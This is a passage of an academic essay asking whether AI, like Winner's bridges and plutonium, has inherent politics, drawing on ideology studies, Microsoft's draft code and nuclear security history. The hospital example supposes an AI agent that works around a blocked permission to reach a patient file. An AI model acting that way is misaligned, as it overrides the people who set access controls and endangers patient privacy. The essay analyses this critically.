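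Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the senators that future tools might help address climate change and cure cancer, but that current systems could not yet do this. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

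Leach's claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is less well supported. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in her text, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them there simply as tech industry and five more as having some current or former tie to it. The belief in great benefits was also less useful to the companies than she suggests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, yet he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The belief in inevitability probably mattered more, since Blumenthal relied on it when he dismissed the pause. If legislators believe that nobody can choose how AI develops, they leave the choice to the companies. However, Leach does not trace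 the testimony's effect on legislation, so she cannot say how much the witnesses changed what Congress did.

### Political opinions in a model's answers

When people call an AI model political, they often mean that its answers lean left or right or favour one country, which is different from politics in Winner's sense. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026) measured such leanings in 19 models. The researchers chose 3,991 politically relevant people from a database of historical figures and asked each model to describe them, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and rated, on a five-point scale, what its writer probably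 thought of the person. The researchers used this indirect method because models answer political questionnaires inconsistently.

They also used 61 tags to label the causes each person supported or opposed, and compared the models' average ratings for each tag. The largest dimension along which the models differed ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and explained 54.7 percent of the variance. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini rated progressive figures most favourably, while xAI's Grok gave higher ratings to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

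The study's title fits the differences between countries better than those between companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, but most people would not have grouped the companies that way by reputation. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' views, and they say they did not try to identify causes. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the grading. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later versions may lean differently.

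Even if every rating were exact, the study would not show that power had shifted, because a favorable description of a dissident gives nobody authority over anyone else. To show a shift, researchers would need to know who relies on the model, whether it changes what they believe or do, and whether they can easily use another one. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, makes the plausible, though untested, prediction that the effects may be small in isolation but substantial at the scale on which people will use these models.

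The study's recommendations bear more directly on Winner's subject, how design distributes power, than its measurements do. Buyl and colleagues oppose laws that would force models to be neutral, because they think neutrality has no agreed definition and governments could abuse it. They would rather have regulators prevent monopolies and make companies disclose the design choices that affect a model's leanings. They also suggest models that users could adjust to their own position. Choosing whether a company or its users set a model's leanings distributes power between them, even if the model's answers are the same either way.

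Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, object to looking for AI's politics inside the system at all. They think critics who want to "open the black box" confuse knowing how a program works with knowing what is at stake in it. In their view, political meaning arises when people interpret, contest and share what a system produces. They discuss people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. One blogger found that the result "sounded like me without being about me", and Reddit users compared their flattering portraits and joked that the description fitted everybody there.

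This is a good reason not to infer a model's influence from its answers alone, since readers may laugh at them. But the evidence comes largely from people who chose to write about the experience, and they are probably more inclined than most to question what they read. Interpretation also gives people only limited power. Longo and Kudina mention gig workers who learn to game ride-share surge pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm. Those drivers gain something, but Uber still sets the pricing and can change it once it notices what they are doing.

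### An illustration: Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This example illustrates how to apply the design claim but is not evidence for it, because Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

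Suppose a hospital clerk asks an AI agent to send out discharge letters, and a permission setting blocks one patient's file. A model trained to put the task first might look for another way to reach the file, while one that followed the draft would stop and report the failure. The draft therefore gives more authority to whoever set the permission, perhaps the hospital's IT manager, and less to the clerk. This may well be right, since the setting may protect the patient, but "human control" does not fully describe it because the clerk and the manager are both human.

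Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). Joerges would say that this power comes from authorisation, and he would be partly right, because contracts and workplace rules decide who counts as authorised. But training also matters, since an IT manager's authority to stop a model would have little effect if the model routinely got around it.

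Microsoft could instead have put finishing the task first, or let each customer decide the order. A regulator could also require a particular order. The hospital can only negotiate or find another supplier, and the clerk has even less say.

The choice is much easier to reverse than a bridge is to rebuild. Microsoft can rewrite the draft in a day, though changing a model already trained on it would take further training. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that Moses's bridges could discriminate consistently only because they were durable, whereas social media algorithms constantly readjust to what users do. They accept that moderation policies give platforms some stability, and a code of conduct is more like such a policy than like a TikTok feed, since it changes when the company decides to change it. Shapiro said that Moses wanted low bridges because a later legislature could not undo them. Later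 managers at Microsoft, by contrast, could drop the company's ranking in an update, and a hospital that relied on it might not notice.

The economics of the arrangement could make it harder for customers to reverse. *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (Birch, 2025) rewrites Winner's question to ask how artifacts fit or fix economic arrangements. An earlier conference version, *Do artefacts have political economy?* (Birch, 2024), used the bridges as an example of designs that "lock us into particular political economies", and treated AI as merely compatible with one. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (boyd, 2026), the sociologist danah boyd makes a related point by separating the technical systems that people call AI from the political and economic project that sustains them. On this view, someone who studies only the ranking in Microsoft's code will miss who owns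 the model and who profits from it.

The objection is fair, but the ranking still matters, because even a model owned by a public agency would need a rule about whether the clerk's request or the manager's permission comes first. Birch's concern with lock-in does change the answer about reversibility. Once the hospital has rewritten its procedures and trained its staff around Microsoft's agents, leaving could take years, while Microsoft could still change the ranking with its next model.

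## Does AI require or favour a particular distribution of power?

Winner's warning about plutonium comes closest to testing the inherent-politics claim, because several countries went on to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel on a commercial scale. The United States was not one of them. President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977, according to Parker (1978) in *The Windscale Inquiry*, a report on plans for a new British reprocessing plant. American utilities kept their reactors running, so a country could refuse plutonium fuel and still have nuclear power. The countries in which to look for the effects Winner feared are therefore Britain, France and Japan.

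### Guarding plutonium in Britain, France and Japan

Britain armed its nuclear police early. Lord Shepherd told the House of Lords in May 1976 that only four civil sites held significant quantities of fissile material, the kind that can be used in a bomb (Hansard, 1976). The government was spending about £2 million on fences, alarms, guard dogs and other security. It also wanted the Atomic Energy Authority's constables, who had until recently been unarmed, to carry guns without individual certificates. Shepherd admitted that this ran "very much against British traditions". According to a summary by NCJRS, an American criminal justice library, the resulting Act also let the constables operate anywhere in Great Britain where they saw a need, instead of only within fifteen miles of their sites. In a Commons debate, one speaker warned that an armed force without proper accountability might be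 "a very dangerous threat to our civil liberties" (Hansard, 1976).

The Act came a year after Ayres's article but four years before Winner's essay, so it is evidence for Winner's argument, but he did not predict it. The physicist Brian Flowers, who led a royal commission on pollution, made the more ambitious British forecast. In *Nuclear Power and the Environment*, Flowers (1976) feared that a security service guarding plutonium would have to infiltrate suspect groups and monitor both nuclear workers and members of the public. He was explicitly looking fifty years ahead, to 2026. But he was worried about a "plutonium economy", in which a country relied on plutonium for much of its energy, and no country has done so.

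Parker found no evidence that guarding plutonium had so far interfered unduly with civil liberties. This finding offers limited reassurance, because national security rules kept him from examining how the authorities vetted workers, their families and their friends. The government had told campaigners that it would put opponents of nuclear power under surveillance only if it believed their activities were "subversive, violent or otherwise unlawful". Civil liberties groups objected that "subversive" could mean almost anything. They also wanted an inquiry into how a large plutonium programme would affect liberty before Britain took the first step towards one. Parker thought this should wait some fifteen years, a delay Ayres had warned against, because how much erosion of liberty people would accept must depend on the alternatives they had by then.

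In response to the attacks of September 2001, the French air force put anti-aircraft missiles near the reprocessing plant at La Hague and widened the no-fly zone around it (AFP, *France Beefs Up Missile Defence At Nuclear Reprocessing Plant*, 2001). Later measures reached people outside the industry. Greenpeace (2003) reports that its activists blocked a truck carrying 150 kilograms of plutonium in the centre of Chalon-sur-Saône and then published sightings of other shipments. That August, the French government classified information about the protection of nuclear materials, including their transport. Greenpeace believed the order was aimed at it, refused to take its pages down, and said that its staff could face jail.

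France has also centralised its checks on people who enter nuclear sites. Theatrum Belli's *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans* describes the command responsible. A 2024 decree set up a police database of people who ask for access and people involved in events that reveal a risk to nuclear security, a category that could include protesters who climb a fence. A group opposed to burying radioactive waste challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court. Plutonium cannot explain all these measures, because the database covers nuclear sites in general. Gendarmes with military weapons also guard ordinary power stations against terrorists, according to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale's *Personnel FLS*.

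Japan did much less. By 2004 it had some 38 tons of separated plutonium stored at home and in Europe, according to Carnegie Endowment (2004). Armed police had guarded its power plants since 2002, but the law did not require background checks on workers, according to OODA Loop's digest of press reports. In 2014 the new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho still had unarmed guards and a small police unit. American officials pressed unsuccessfully for a stronger force, according to Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. American experts also wanted full background checks on the plant's 2,400 workers, according to South China Morning Post's *US sees lax security at Japan’s nuclear sites as terror risk*.

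Japan is an imperfect test, because European plants were reprocessing its fuel in 2004 and its own reprocessing plant at Rokkasho had not yet opened ten years later. The Americans also thought the arrangements were reckless. A state can evidently hold tons of plutonium without vetting its workers, but that doesn't mean it can do so safely.

Evidence from the three countries supports the weaker form of the claim for internal conditions. Plutonium is strongly compatible with armed guards, vetting and secrecy inside the industry, although governments differed in how far they went. The evidence on external conditions is thinner. The French secrecy order restricted campaigners, but Hayes's prediction of a totalitarian state failed in all three countries. Ayres's most alarming predictions, citywide searches and martial law, remain untested because he expected them only after somebody had stolen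 plutonium. Covert surveillance is harder to judge because it would leave little public trace.

### What writers say AI requires

The boldest claim about AI puts it in the same class as the atom bomb, among technologies that demand a particular social order. The writer Jürgen Geuter calls AI a fascist artifact, and in a passage that appears in OSNews' *AI as a fascist artifact* he describes it as a machine for replacing truth "with what a tech elite wants it to be". According to the blogger flyingpenguin's reply, *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, Geuter relies on Winner's account of this class. Since fascism is a way of ordering a whole society, his claim is that AI requires certain external conditions.

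The reply objects that Geuter's evidence, such as Palantir's military software, concerns who owns AI and what they do with it. This seems right. To show that AI requires fascism, Geuter would need to rule out other ways of running it, such as the reply's example of Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities that people can run on their own machines.

In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) make a narrower claim about AI in government. They use both halves of Winner's scheme and think that readers have neglected the second half. They argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure "requires" a new, horizontal form of governance and "attracts" partnerships with private companies. The first claim is about what AI requires inside government. The second claim is about strong compatibility, and mostly about external conditions, because it concerns the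 state's dependence on outside firms.

The claim about partnerships is easier to defend. A ministry that lacks engineers and data centres will be tempted to buy from a company that has them, even though it could hire staff and run an open-weight model itself. The claim that AI requires a particular distribution of power has to meet a higher standard. A tax office could train a model on its own records and manage it through its ordinary chain of command, so defenders of this stronger claim would have to explain why that could not work.

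Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, starts from George Orwell's view that tanks favour despotism because they are complex and expensive, while rifles and muskets are "inherently democratic". In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) recalls that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in November 2022. By August 2025 he found the situation "much less clear", because more organisations could build models and people could do useful work with small ones on their own computers. Stanley, who also cites Winner, asks whether language models tend to empower ordinary people or a few companies, which is a question about external conditions and strong compatibility. He doesn't think that such a tendency settles the outcome. Independent broadcasters and free speech rights can offset television's centralising tendency,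 and a government can counter the photocopier's decentralising tendency by tracing its output.

Other researchers reason from technical features to political effects without building their analysis on Winner's categories. In the Oxford paper *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) list four features of surveillance and censorship systems that they say amplify authoritarian power: massive data collection, opaque inference, automated decisions and no human in the loop. They want researchers to develop safeguards such as stronger privacy protection and interpretable models. If those safeguards would work, the four features are design choices, and the paper supports Winner's first claim more than his second.

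A comparison of six systems supports the same conclusion. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia. They followed each through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight and the pooling of administrative data, under both democratic and autocratic governments, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the type of regime.

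They also found that both centralised and fragmented systems could enable such practices. A centralised system run by a security service may escape formal oversight, while in a fragmented one nobody is clearly responsible. This counts against the idea that decentralising AI would by itself make it democratic. But the researchers chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so the study cannot show whether AI in general favours authoritarian rule. They write that AI does not create authoritarian practices, although it can make them cheaper and extend their reach.

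Writers can cite Winner without claiming that AI requires or favours a particular distribution of power. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, cite him for the view that "any and every technological system is political". They use this view to argue that the people an AI system affects should have a say in what counts as safe, which implies that its design is still open to choice.

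### Training a model and running one

Whether AI centralises power depends partly on which stage of the work one looks at. Training the most capable models is very expensive. *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (Stanley, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost over $100 million to train and took 25,000 specialised chips. Stanley thought that the gains from larger training runs had levelled off and that the ability to train models was spreading. Models have improved greatly since then, and the strongest still come from a handful of companies, so small developers cannot count on a plateau to let them catch up.

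Running a finished model takes far fewer resources than training one. Stanley (2025) writes in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* that by late 2024 people could run models as powerful as GPT-4 on consumer laptops. By August 2025, the website Hugging Face offered more than 1.9 million models to download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, puts the usual gap at around six months, although he notes that estimates vary.

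With a gap of this size, a company has exclusive control of each new ability for only a few months, although some company always has the newest one. Being a few months behind matters little to a school that wants help with timetables, but it matters more to a business or an army whose rivals have the better model.

Downloading a model also gives people only limited independence from its maker. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025) distinguishes open-weight models, which come with their finished parameters, from fully open ones, such as Apertus, which also come with their training data and methods. People who have only the weights can run and modify the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch, and they depend on its maker for the next version.

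Convenience also favours the large companies. Stanley compares AI with email. Anyone can host their own email, but most people get it from Google or a few other firms because, as the founder of the messaging service Signal put it, "people don't want to run their own servers". This is at most strong compatibility, since people who dislike the arrangement can leave it.

The blogger who answered Geuter thinks that AI concentrates power because of how it is financed and owned, not because of what it is. His own comparison with nuclear weapons complicates this. In 1961 the American army introduced the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that three soldiers could fire. This decentralised the firing, but producing the weapon still took a state with secret laboratories and enormous capital. "The model does not need its lab," he writes, whereas the bomb "always and still needs the state". That is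 true of running a model, but developing the next frontier model still takes a rich lab.

The technology currently favours large producers, but it does not determine whether they are companies, universities or governments, or whether they publish their models' weights. Birch's emphasis on economic arrangements is useful here. Apertus, for example, came from public institutions. The scale needed could also change. In the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese company DeepSeek released powerful models that had cost far less to train than earlier ones. The evidence therefore indicates that training is strongly compatible with large organisations, but does not require that private companies control AI.

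### Guarding dangerous models

A different argument for centralised control closely resembles the one about plutonium. Suppose a model could help a small group make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to vet and monitor its staff to stop thieves from copying the weights. Governments would have to keep track of advanced chips and large data centres to stop anyone else from training a similar model. If people could misuse the model through an ordinary account, somebody would have to watch the users too. Stanley mentions that one security centre has already advised the US government to work with AI companies to share "suspicious patterns of user behavior".

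The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Some people would want to use one, so he argues that a civilisation could survive only with extremely effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. For other black balls, it would also need strong global governance.

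In Winner's terms, this is a claim about required external conditions, though Bostrom does not build on Winner. The claim is conditional, because Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology is possible. His example helps to explain why plutonium did less damage to liberty than Ayres feared. Nuclear bombs need a rare material, which governments can guard without watching most people. If a dangerous technology needed only common materials, governments would have to watch the people who might use it.

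In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They think governments could not enforce such limits for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of any given capability keeps falling. They also think limits would leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer to strengthen defences where the harm would occur. Email providers, for example, can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

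Narayanan and Kapoor do not build on Winner either, but they agree with his account of plutonium in expecting strict control of a dangerous technology to concentrate power. They dispute that AI is dangerous enough to need such control. Their position is persuasive for fraud, where a filter can fail many times without disaster. It is less persuasive for a new pathogen, where a single failure could kill many people and a vaccine might come too late. The argument for guarding models therefore depends on whether the models give people abilities that later defences cannot contain.

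The comparison with plutonium fails most clearly because model weights can be copied. Police can take back stolen plutonium, but recovering one copy of a model's weights does nothing about the others, so Ayres's citywide searches would be pointless for a model that had spread. The owner also still has the weights after a theft and may not notice it. The developer therefore has to prevent the first leak, which makes the case for strict security inside the company stronger than it was for plutonium.

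Technical fixes are also less secure for AI than for plutonium. Parker was satisfied that suppliers could almost eliminate the risk from terrorists by briefly irradiating plutonium fuel, which would make it too dangerous for thieves to handle. A developer could try something comparable by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, but people who have the model's weights can train it further. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) describes how the search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove Chinese government censorship. Someone else could try the same method to put the dangerous material back, although Stanley thinks omissions from the original training data may be harder to undo.

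Training a frontier model is easier to detect than copying one. Weights can cross a border over the internet, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. In this respect, the chips are more like plutonium than the weights are. A government that monitored only the largest data centres could leave most people alone, at least until training became cheap enough for smaller data centres to produce dangerous models too.

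Plutonium also has few uses, so restricting it inconveniences few people. Ayres expected loyalty checks to affect thousands of workers at a limited number of sites. People use language models to write letters, search records and program computers. A rule that required companies to watch for dangerous uses would make them monitor all of this ordinary work, including the hospital clerk's discharge letters.
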